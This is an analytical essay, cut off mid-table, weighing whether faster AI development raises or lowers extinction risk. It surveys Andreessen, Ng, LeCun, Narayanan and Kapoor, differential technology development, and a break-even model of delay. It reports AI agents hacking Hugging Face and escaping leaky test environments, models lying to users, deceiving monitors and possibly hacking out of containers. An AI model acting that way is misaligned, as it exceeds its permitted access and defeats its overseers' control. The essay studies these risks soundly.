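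Marc Andreessen makes the most sweeping version of this case in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay published by a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded, which invests in AI companies. He credits human intelligence with science, medicine and a 10,000-fold rise in living standards over 4,000 years, and expects AI to extend these gains. He concedes that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm, but argues that the same abilities make it useful to the people trying to stop them. He therefore wants major efforts to use AI in "cyberdefense, in biological defense, in hunting terrorists". In January 2026, a16z reissued a podcast about the essay, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023).

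Proponents of this view argue that humanity faces a real risk of extinction even without AI, and that more intelligence lowers that risk. Because AI supplies intelligence cheaply and in large amounts, they argue, slowing its development leaves people exposed to the risk for longer.

Andreessen doesn't give enough support for the claim that more intelligence lowers the risk of extinction. He points out that smarter people tend to be healthier, richer and longer-lived, but it doesn't follow that a smarter civilisation lasts longer. People have used their intelligence to develop vaccines and telescopes that can spot asteroids, but also nuclear weapons and the ability to engineer viruses. Most specialists now consider such human-made dangers much more likely to end humanity than natural ones.

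### From "AI can help" to "AI should come faster"

Hardly anyone denies that AI can help against some of these threats. The stronger claim, that AI development should therefore speed up, holds only if slowing the frontier labs would noticeably delay that protection and AI would remove more risk than it creates.

Ng defends the second of these premises with a calculation. He told the Senate forum that three things would have to happen for AI to take over and wipe out humanity in the next hundred years, and he estimated the chance of each. A leading AI system would have to adopt a goal that involves killing everyone (less than 0.1%), other leading systems would have to fail to raise the alarm or stop it (less than 1%), and the first system would have to gain the means to kill everyone (less than 1%). Multiplying these estimates gives his figure of one in ten million. He offered the calculation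 as an illustration and called some of his assumptions debatable.

Multiplying the percentages is valid only if each later one is the chance of that step *given that* the earlier ones have happened, and those chances could be much higher. Labs train their models by similar methods on similar data, so a flaw that turned one system against people might also be present in the systems meant to catch it. A system that could form and hide such a plan would also be unusually good at getting the means to carry it out. If the last two steps each had a 50% chance once the first had happened, the total would be 0.1% × 50% × 50%, or one in 4,000. That is 2,500 times Ng's figure, even though it keeps his estimate of the chance that a leading system goes wrong.

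Much of the dispute depends on the size of this number, even by his opponents' reasoning. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) accepts that the benefits of AI could justify the risks if the risks were negligible, and gives under 0.001% per century as an example of negligible. Ng's figure is a hundred times lower than that, so if he is right, the risk is negligible by this standard, whereas a risk of one in 4,000 would be 25 times too high.

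Andreessen rejects the danger more bluntly. He argues that AI is code that people own and control, with no goals of its own, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. His main argument for speed is that Chinese dominance is the greatest risk of all, and he wants the West to drive AI into its economy and society "as fast and hard as we possibly can". This may be a reason for the United States to go faster than China, but not for the whole world to speed up, and a pandemic or an asteroid would threaten both countries.

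Replies to the September 2026 warnings made similar points, none of which depends on AI protecting humanity. President Donald Trump dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity and said his priority was staying ahead of China, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). Constantin reported that Ng said the industry was stoking fear to gain publicity and shape regulation, as it had earlier in the boom. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that AI must be safe but that doomsday warnings should not be used to justify new rules, according to the Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026).

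Ng's clearest argument about delay concerns regulation. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a 2023 letter in The Batch, he wrote that AI could help people live longer and healthier lives, and that ill-advised laws were one of the few things that could prevent this. He thought requiring licences for large models would "dramatically slow down innovation", especially for open-source developers. But he wants rules for particular uses of AI, such as medical devices and self-driving cars. A law could therefore delay some protective uses without affecting others, depending on what it covers.

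Hassabis makes the weak claim but not the strong one. He told Time in 2022 that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", and Axios (2025) reported his warning that AI becomes harder to keep safe as its development becomes more of a race. Windows Central reported that he did not think AI systems warranted a pause, but in September 2026 he supported the direction of Dario Amodei's call to slow down.

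### Pandemics

AI has contributed most clearly to the biology behind medicines and vaccines. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, which helps researchers understand what the protein does and how a drug or an antibody might attach to it. Biologists had determined about 170,000 protein structures by experiment over several decades. AlphaFold was trained on them, and within a year it had predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science (Hassabis and Manyika, 2024). DeepMind released them all for free. According to Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution*, the company says scientists have used AlphaFold in work on malaria vaccines and antibiotic resistance.

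AI has also helped detect disease outbreaks. BlueDot, a Canadian company whose software scans news reports and other data for signs of disease, alerted its clients to an unusual pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, though this early warning did not stop the pandemic.

Ng hopes that AI will dramatically speed up the response to the next pandemic. But designing a vaccine was already fast in 2020. Moderna settled the genetic sequence for its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January, and spent most of the rest of the year testing the vaccine in people and learning to make it in bulk. AI might shorten testing by choosing better candidates, so that fewer trials fail. It can't make a volunteer's immune system respond sooner, and factories would still have to produce billions of doses. The biggest gain might come from having vaccines against whole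 families of viruses ready before an outbreak, though that remains a hope.

The same tools can help an attacker. Hassabis told Time that a system built to find cures could be made to find toxins if someone inverted its goals. Fabio Urbina and colleagues had already done this as a test, in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). Their software normally penalised drug candidates for toxicity. They made it reward toxicity instead, and in under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX, none of which they made. A similar reversal might be possible for viruses, which, unlike chemical weapons, can spread from person to person.

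Ng replied that advice is harder to carry out than to get. He told the Senate forum that anyone can get advice from ChatGPT on how to win an Olympic medal, but winning one is still very hard. Most of the biologists he had asked thought making a bioweapon would be hard even with AI. He also expected a warning before this changed, because well-funded drug companies would be producing cures quickly and cheaply before a poorly funded terrorist group could make dangerous organisms.

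New cures might come too late to warn regulators that AI could help people build biological weapons, because a drug must pass years of trials and a weapon needs no approval. Regulators would do better to watch how quickly drug companies produce promising candidates in the laboratory. Metavert's *Existential Threats and Artificial Intelligence Solutions* makes a better argument in favour of AI, that people who want to build biological weapons will try with or without it. If so, holding back defensive AI would mainly hurt the defenders. But this assumes that AI would not greatly increase the number of people who could succeed.

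A natural pandemic is unlikely to kill everyone. The Black Death may have killed a third of Europe's population, and humanity recovered. A disease that kills its hosts quickly has less time to spread, and some people live in very remote places. But an engineered pathogen could combine traits that rarely occur together in nature, such as a long symptomless period and a very high death rate, and an attacker could release several at once. Pandemics are the best case for AI as protection but also the hardest one, because AI could help someone create the engineered pathogens that are most likely to cause extinction.

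### Nuclear war

It is hard to name anything AI has done so far to make nuclear war less likely. Analysts could use it to search satellite images for hidden missile sites, which would make arms-control treaties easier to verify. Metavert suggests that language models could help people negotiate. Hassabis hopes that nearly free clean energy would end much of the competition over scarce resources, which he calls a major source of conflict. But people also fight over territory, religion and status, and he accepts that the desire for power would probably remain.

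AI could also make a war more likely. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A better system might not have made the mistake, but if commanders came to rely on faster automatic analysis, an officer in Petrov's position might have less time or inclination to doubt it. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

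Even a full nuclear war might not cause extinction. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022) modelled the famine that would follow if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight and ruined harvests. They estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. That would leave a few billion alive, although models can predict little about how they would fare in the following decades. Preventing such a war would be an enormous good whether or not it threatened the whole species. But AI's role in preventing one is so far almost entirely hypothetical, and treaties and cautious leaders can also prevent it.

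### Asteroids

An asteroid like the one that wiped out most dinosaurs could plausibly kill everyone, so an asteroid strike is the clearest extinction threat on Ng's list. It is also one of the least urgent. A team of astronomers concluded that an asteroid big enough to end civilisation probably won't hit Earth for at least 1,000 years, according to a news item reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation (2023).

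AI has a modest role in defending Earth from asteroids. Astronomers use machine learning to separate real moving objects from flaws in telescope images, and it could find fainter asteroids in existing data. To deflect an asteroid, people need a telescope that can detect it years in advance and a spacecraft that can reach it. In 2022, without needing a frontier AI model, NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour.

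*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) says that an aligned superintelligence could protect people from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, either by inventing defences or by settling space, so that civilisation would survive the loss of Earth. Settlements in space might also protect against dangers that nobody has thought of. But the paper finds these natural risks so small that, if they were the only other risks, delaying superintelligence would still reduce the total danger. If the next dangerous asteroid is centuries away, for example, a ten-year delay adds almost no risk from asteroids.

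### Climate change

Ng's example is ClimaX, a Microsoft model that helps scientists understand weather and climate. Better forecasts save lives in storms and heatwaves but don't slow global warming. To slow it, AI would have to help replace fossil fuels, and Hassabis puts his hopes in fusion. DeepMind has made some progress on fusion. In 2022, it reported with Swiss physicists that an AI system had learned to control the magnets that hold the superheated fuel in place inside an experimental reactor. No fusion plant supplies a power grid yet. Meanwhile, AI uses a lot of electricity, some of it from fossil fuels, so its net effect on emissions is still uncertain.

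Climate change doesn't fit easily into an argument about extinction. It could kill and displace a great many people, and Ng himself wrote of "depopulation", but it is hard to describe a plausible amount of warming that would make the whole planet uninhabitable. It might raise other risks, for example by causing famines that lead to war. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries already exist, and the obstacles to using more of them include planning rules, a shortage of power lines, and politics. Hassabis may be right that countries won't cooperate in time, but a new source of energy would face many of the same obstacles.

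### Finding and fixing software flaws

Nobody can yet measure how much AI protects against a pandemic that hasn't happened, but in cybersecurity people count the flaws they find and fix. Frontier models are now very good at finding these flaws, so cybersecurity is also a better test than AlphaFold of whether the newest general-purpose AI protects people.

Ng predicted in 2023 that defenders would have the advantage if flaws became easier to expose. He argued that open-source software, which anyone can inspect, is often very secure because people quickly patch the flaws that others find. The one realistic danger he saw was that a powerful attacker, such as a foreign state, might use advanced AI against a regional bank that had nothing comparable.

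Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the number of vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, which means that the number of exploited flaws has doubled too, from roughly 700 to more than 1,400.

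Some defenders have kept up. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any previous full year, and credits language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Smaller projects have had more trouble. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its AI has found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% of the total had been fixed.

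The ledger shows the backlog at one moment, and maintainers may clear much of it in time. AI did not create these flaws, and defenders are better off knowing about them. But other people's AI can find the same flaws, and an attacker might use any of them until it is fixed. So far the evidence supports Ng's worry about unequal defenders better than his expectation that defenders would have the advantage over attackers.

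If repairs fall behind discoveries in software, they will probably fall further behind in biology, unless AI gets much better at practical work as well as thinking. Software is one of the easiest things to repair, because a company can send a fix to every customer in the world within hours and at almost no cost. A vaccine has to be tested in trials, manufactured and given to billions of people.

### Building the protection first

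Some people respond to this problem by trying to change the order in which technologies arrive. In a 2002 paper on extinction, Nick Bostrom called this *differential technological development* and argued that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers from nature or other technologies. This can help even if no technology is stopped forever. For example, if someone will eventually build both a dangerous virus and the vaccine against it, the world is much safer when the vaccine comes first.

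Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Technology Development*, described three ways to reduce the risks of a technology. Researchers can make it safer, build defences against it, or find a less risky substitute that brings the same benefits. An AI lab could do all three by improving its monitoring, helping other companies patch their software, and using a narrow model for a job that doesn't need a general one.

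Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, named the idea "d/acc" in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). The name is a reply to "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. The *d* stands mainly for "defensive", but also for "decentralised" and "democratic", because he fears that a government or company might use the need for protection as an excuse to control everyone. He wants faster progress on things like air filters, early detection of disease, vaccines and software that mathematicians can prove secure, because these help people defend themselves and are little use to attackers.

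Buterin supports faster development of defensive technology, but not of AI in general. He thinks AI deserves unusual caution because, unlike other technologies, it could become a new kind of mind that surpasses people. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he favoured making people legally liable for harm caused by AI. If liability proved too weak, he wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

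The idea is easiest to apply to tools with one purpose. An air filter protects people and is very hard to turn into a weapon. A frontier model is much harder to classify because attackers can use the same flaw-finding skill as defenders. Labs can still help defenders get ahead of attackers by giving defenders a new model first or by refusing dangerous requests, but only while they control the model. Hassabis pointed out that once developers release a good model openly, the whole world can use it for anything, whereas Ng expects open release to make AI safer the way it made other software safer.

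Differential development does not settle whether AI should come sooner or later, either. Bostrom's case for having superintelligence before synthetic biology assumes that the superintelligence is aligned. Someone who doubts that labs can build an aligned one would want the opposite order, though that person and Bostrom could both support air filters.

It does weaken the strong claim, though. AlphaFold is a specialised system, and none of the air filters, vaccine factories or asteroid telescopes need a superintelligence. A slowdown that applied only to the largest general-purpose models would not affect most of this work. Supporters of speed can answer that the newest general models are the ones finding thousands of software flaws, and that later ones might do as much for medicine. This answer is stronger for protection that is close to existing abilities than for protection that only a superintelligence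 could provide, because a superintelligence would also bring the danger that alarms the lab researchers.

### People who expect both

Many who fear AI also expect it to protect people. Hassabis worries about criminals or hostile states misusing AI and about whether people can stay in charge of systems that improve themselves. He calls both problems extremely hard. He told Time that the size of the risk from AI itself is unknown and that researchers should measure it and deal with it in advance, but he also said that DeepMind has a moral duty to help with cyber defence and biosecurity. Jakub Pachocki wants a slowdown and powerful AI for defenders, and Dario Amodei has written at length about the diseases AI might cure.

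The overlap is smaller on the other side. Andreessen accepts that AI will help people do harm but dismisses the danger of losing control of it, and Ng sees no plausible path to extinction. If they are right, even modest protection from AI could justify developing it quickly. If Hassabis is right that nobody can yet quantify the danger, even very large benefits don't show that AI should come sooner, because a cure for cancer, for example, would be of little use if people lost control of AI.

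## The view that extinction is the wrong worry

Yann LeCun isn't worried "at all" that AI will wipe out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), though his fellow Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have voiced fear of AI. He also thinks that language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will not lead to real intelligence, which would mean they can't overpower humanity or rescue it.

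Others dismiss the worry for different reasons. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to slow the effects of AI, however capable it becomes. Critics such as the linguist Emily Bender want people to look at AI companies and the harm their products already do.

### LeCun's engineering argument

LeCun left Meta after 12 years to found AMI Labs, which raised a reported $1 billion to build a different kind of AI, as Dina (2026) wrote in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He has money at stake too, since his company gains if investors lose confidence in language models.

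A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word of a text. LeCun says this doesn't give it a reliable grasp of physical laws or the effects of its actions, as Nam (2026) reported in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*. AMI is building *world models*, which predict how a situation will change if the system takes a given action.

LeCun described such a system in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Before acting, it would use its world model to predict the results of several courses of action. A separate part would score each result by how bad it was, and the system would choose the course of action with the lowest score. Engineers would fix some of the scoring rules permanently, for example by giving a very high score to any result in which a person is injured. The machine would then have the goals its builders gave it, and if it behaved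 badly, they could adjust the scoring and try again.

He also sees current systems as an engineering problem. He said that when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the test environments meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable". 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that in Seoul that October, he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction and opposed slowing development. He said there that building AI is safer than building jet aircraft if developers set proper safety standards, and that AI improves gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear.

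### Which of his predictions have failed

LeCun has underestimated language models before. In 2022 he said that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn from text alone that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, models correctly answered questions like this.

In 2023 he gave a mathematical reason to expect models to fail on long tasks. If each word a model writes has a small chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, the chance that an answer of *n* words is correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 1,000-word answer would be right about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-word answer about once in 22,000 attempts.

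But labs have trained models to work through a problem at length before answering, and these models often notice a mistake and start again. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 AI proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. LeCun accepts that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026). When he said in Seoul that AI only reproduces what people already know, he made exceptions for mathematics and software.

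Those are large exceptions. AI research consists mostly of mathematics and software, so AI could speed it up without understanding the physical world. LeCun's claim about robots has held up better, since they still struggle with household chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. But that is weak evidence about whether AI can design its successor. LeCun may still be right that superintelligence would need a new architecture, and his own company is trying to build part of one.

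### Do AI systems have the goals people give them?

People who fear extinction reply that nobody writes goals into a language model as LeCun's design would require. Engineers reward certain behaviour, and the model acquires whatever tendencies earned the reward. Daniel Kokotajlo, in an interview quoted by Prospect, described AI systems blatantly lying to users although "that wasn't what their instructions were" and their training was not supposed to teach them to lie. Stiennon (2026), a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that the algorithms for aligning AI don't always work and that developers probably won't fix the problems before AI becomes much more powerful.

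LeCun's account of the July incident supports this reply. OpenAI didn't want its agents to hack Hugging Face. If they did it to complete the task OpenAI had set, then a system can follow its instructions and still do something nobody wanted. Better test environments might have stopped them, but LeCun says that many labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, and labs that are bad at preventing such accidents will keep having them.

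His comparison with jets also depends heavily on "proper safety standards". Regulators certify a jet before it carries passengers. The standards Jakub Pachocki proposes for frontier models would work similarly and could slow development considerably.

Like LeCun, Bengio thinks AI can be redesigned to be safer. His nonprofit, LawZero, has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany to build advanced AI that is safe by design. But he worries about what companies will do before anyone has built it. He says that humanity is "losing control" of AI and wants guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

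Marcus presumes that superintelligence will exist eventually, but he has never seen anyone explain carefully how one with a motive to kill people would manage to kill all of them. He considers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best attempt, but finds it unconvincing on this point. He thinks such writers underestimate humanity and don't understand war.

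Yudkowsky and Soares answer that someone playing chess against the best program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. This is fair if AI's advantage over humanity is as great as the program's over the player. But chess starts with equal forces and fixed rules, whereas people start with control of the power stations, factories and armies. The analogy also shows only that people would lose, and they could lose control without dying out.

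### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compared AI with electricity and the internet, which they called "normal" technologies even though both transformed society. They expected AI's largest effects to take decades and saw AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They didn't base their argument on limits to what language models can do.

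They distinguished four stages by which a technology reaches the world. *Invention* produces a new method, such as the language model, and *innovation* turns it into products. *Adoption* is the decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is its spread through society as people and organisations change how they work. Progress can be very fast at the first stage and slow at the others.

Organisations that make serious decisions have reason to be cautious about adopting AI. A program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate when its developer tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old.

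AI also needs time to learn from the world. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but it took more than two decades because their mistakes could kill people.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from deployment, where people have time to notice failures and respond. They wanted governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents. An email filter, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it. They warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

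They called catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. They also objected to basing policy on P(doom) figures, which they considered ungrounded.

### What changed in 2026

In November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor announced a research nonprofit called STABL with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) explained its outlook with a chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the obstacles to that transformation. The three researchers observe that lab leaders who expect a century of progress in a few years take the power seriously but not the obstacles, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing AI's capabilities. People who want AI to fit existing jobs and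 rules take the obstacles seriously but not the power. The researchers want to take both seriously.

They now say they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it. This is partly a change of emphasis. STABL seeks early warning of self-improvement, whereas the 2025 essay already allowed that it might speed up AI research without limit but treated it as secondary because deployment would still set the pace of AI's effects.

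The authors do not accept that AI can carry out open-ended research on its own. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks where success is easy to verify. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by frontier agents. This gap helps explain how AI can prove hard theorems, which a computer can check, without replacing scientists. But much AI research is also easy to check, because an experiment can show whether a new training method improves a model's score. Agents could greatly speed up that part while people still chose the questions.

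The three authors still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects, though none of their four main theses includes a number of years. But they don't treat slow institutions as a fixed limit. If AI finds drugs faster than clinical trials can test them, they want researchers to ask how to make the trials faster and more efficient.

### The case that AI is not normal

Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, replied to the 2025 essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group argues that the boldest users, rather than the most cautious, will determine how fast AI spreads. It wrote that there were still no good AI tools for predicting sepsis, but that doctors had started consulting ChatGPT without waiting for hospital approval. One study it cited found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

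They put more weight on the labs, which can use their latest models immediately and face little regulation. In their forecast, AI that automates AI research becomes extremely capable inside a lab before most of the economy has adopted it. It then helps remove the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing governments to reduce bureaucracy.

The example of the doctors is weak, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan hasn't given it control of the hospital. The argument about labs is much stronger, though Google DeepMind's steady pace up to October 2026 suggests that AI can run into bottlenecks even there. But the July incident counts against the view that risks come mainly from deployment, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks wouldn't have prevented the break-in.

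Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment when recursive self-improvement arrives. AI Futures Project also expects no sudden jump, but answers that a continuous rise can still be too steep to survive, as the face of Mount Everest would be for a skier. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies.

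AI Futures Project also rejects the idea that speculative risks form a separate class. It compares the dispute over AI to one in early March 2020, when some people extrapolated the spread of COVID-19 and others thought a global disaster unlikely because such disasters are rare. People who waited for proof acted too late. The group accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of assuming that people who are unsure enough about a danger should act as if they were safe.

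That criticism is unfair, since Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience because they are uncertain. But resilience measures such as email filters and software patches, which work well against criminals who use AI, would do much less against a system that could find a way around every defence. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI would gain so large an advantage. In 2025 they predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI Futures Project sees no reason why the abilities of the best humans should be the limit of what is possible.

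### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

AI could remain a normal technology and still do great harm. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect problems such as inequality. A review of their essay on the legal site Jotwell points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws against harms that AI already causes or soon will, such as misinformation, deepfakes, lost jobs and environmental damage.

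For other critics, these harms are the main issue. After the March 2023 open letter called for a pause, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Bender and two colleagues replied that AI's harms are already here and result from what people and companies do. They named worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues had warned that pursuing machines that outperform people tends to concentrate resources and decisions in "an engineering elite".

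Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "artificial intelligence" doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies, existing or soon to exist, although people use the idea to decide where resources should go. If she is right, it makes little sense to ask whether "AI" will kill everyone. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, argue that the problem lies with the systems, the companies behind them, and governments increasingly "in the thrall of those companies".

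Marcus blames the people who warn of doom for making the frontier labs richer and more powerful. He argues that, over a decade, each warning led investors to put in billions more. It is hard to know how much the warnings contributed, since investors would also have considered the labs' products and sales. LeCun thinks the warnings frighten the public and calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

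Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs suing AI companies over copyright, argues that science-fiction scenarios are mainly "a vessel for fear" and don't point to realistic policies. But in *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026), he finds it plausible that an AI system could hack its way out of its container. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Carl Franzen (2026) worries more about people using AI to "oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspect that lab leaders who want to slow AI down may be acting out of self-interest, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

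Researchers have tested part of the claim that talk of extinction is a distraction. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. A September 2026 poll by Blue Rose Research also suggests that people can hold both worries. Franzen reports that 64% of respondents thought advanced AI was likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually, and 80% expected extensive job losses within five to ten years. (A think tank has criticised the firm's AI polling for leading questions.)

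These results are good evidence about the public, but a survey experiment can't show how legislators and funders divide their limited time and money. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* supports a milder version of the complaint. It shares much of the concern about self-improving AI, but observes that people have detailed plans for building and aligning AI and say little about preparing society for it.

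Governments' record gives the critics less support. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, policymakers moved away from existential risk, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*. If talk of extinction had been the main obstacle to action on other harms, that action should have become easier. Instead, the United States and Britain declined to sign even the summit's general declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. One summit can't settle the matter, but this one suggests governments have other reasons to avoid commitments on AI.

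### Rules that serve both concerns

People who fear extinction also reply that many rules would reduce both kinds of harm. In 2021 the policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the two camps seek an *incompletely theorised agreement*, a term from legal theory for when people support the same measure for different reasons.

Some measures could address both present harms and the risk of extinction. The freedom to speak out that lab employees requested in their June 2024 letter would help an employee who discovers that a hiring program discriminates as much as one who discovers that a model is deceiving its monitors. Independent audits, compulsory reports of serious incidents, and legal liability for damage would also serve both purposes. Bengio's list of dangers from AI agents includes cyberattacks and the manipulation of human behaviour, and he wants democratic safeguards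 as well as treaties.

Some rules would address only one camp's concerns. A limit on the computing power used to train new models would not help someone who has already lost a job to an existing one, and a ban on deepfakes would not stop a superintelligence. Some measures against extinction could even worsen the harms that the critics care about. Licences for frontier models might shield the largest companies from competition, and inspections of data centres for dangerous training could give governments another tool of surveillance. An agreement between the two camps would therefore have to cover who issues the licences and what the inspectors may see.

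## Weighing faster AI against delay

Most people who want AI to slow down and most who want it to speed up share the goal of human survival. Delay gives researchers time to make advanced AI safer, but it also leaves people exposed for longer to dangers that advanced AI might remove. Which effect is larger depends on a few numbers, and a short calculation shows how each one affects the result.

### A break-even model

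Let *h* be the yearly background risk and *k* the yearly risk of extinction after advanced AI has arrived safely. The arrival itself carries a one-time risk of *p* if it happens now and *q* if it happens after a delay of *T* years.

Suppose the aim is for humanity to be alive on some distant date, *H* years from now. A constant yearly risk *h* leaves a chance of exp(−*hT*) of surviving *T* years, where exp means the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. If AI arrives now, people have to survive the arrival and then *H* years at the new level of risk, and the chance of that is (1 − *p*) × exp(−*kH*). If AI arrives later, they have to survive the wait, the arrival and the remaining years, and the chance is exp(−*hT*) × (1 − *q*) × exp(−*k*(*H* − *T*)). Dividing both expressions by exp(−*kH*) removes the distant date, so delay raises the chance of survival when

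exp(−(*h* − *k*)*T*) × (1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*.

The assumption most favorable to AI as a protector is *k* = 0, meaning that a safe arrival permanently ends every other danger. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a ten-year delay is exp(−0.01), or about 99%. If the risk from AI now is 10%, delay improves the odds of survival only when 1 − *q* exceeds 0.9 ÷ 0.99, so *q* must be below about 9.1%. Ten years of safety research would therefore need to reduce the risk from AI by only about 0.9 percentage points.

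If AI carries a 1% risk now, the same delay is worthwhile only if *q* falls below 0.005%, or one in 20,000. The table gives this threshold for other combinations, again with a ten-year delay and *k* = 0.

| Yearly background risk | AI risk now: 25% | AI risk now: 10% | AI risk now: 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% (natural hazards alone) | just under 25% | just under 10% | just under 1% |
| 0.1% | 24.2% | 9.1% | 0.005% |
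| 1% | 17.1% | 0.5% | delay never pays |

When the risks are small, delay is justified if each year of it lowers the risk from AI by more than roughly *h* − *k*. If we count only natural hazards, at about one in a million a year, almost any reduction in AI risk justifies waiting.

The case for delay therefore depends on how far the risk from AI would fall, not on how high it is. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* offers the simpler rule that delay tends to reduce total risk when the risk from AI is high compared with all the others. That rule works only if researchers make progress during the delay. If the risk is 50% now and would still be 50% in ten years, it is a strong reason never to build the system, but waiting ten years to build it would not make it safer.

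The result also depends on how much AI would reduce the background risk. If AI arrived safely but only halved the 0.1% background risk, *q* would have to fall from 10% to about 9.5%, rather than 9.1%, for delay to be worthwhile. If advanced AI raised the background risk, perhaps by making dangerous viruses easier to design, delay would be worthwhile even if AI itself became no safer.

### Toby Ord's estimates

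The best-known numerical estimates of these risks are in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord estimated the chance that each of several sources of risk would cause an existential catastrophe, in his broad sense of the term, in the next hundred years. He warned that any of the figures could easily be three times too high or too low.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next century |
|---|---|
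| All natural hazards together | 1 in 10,000 |
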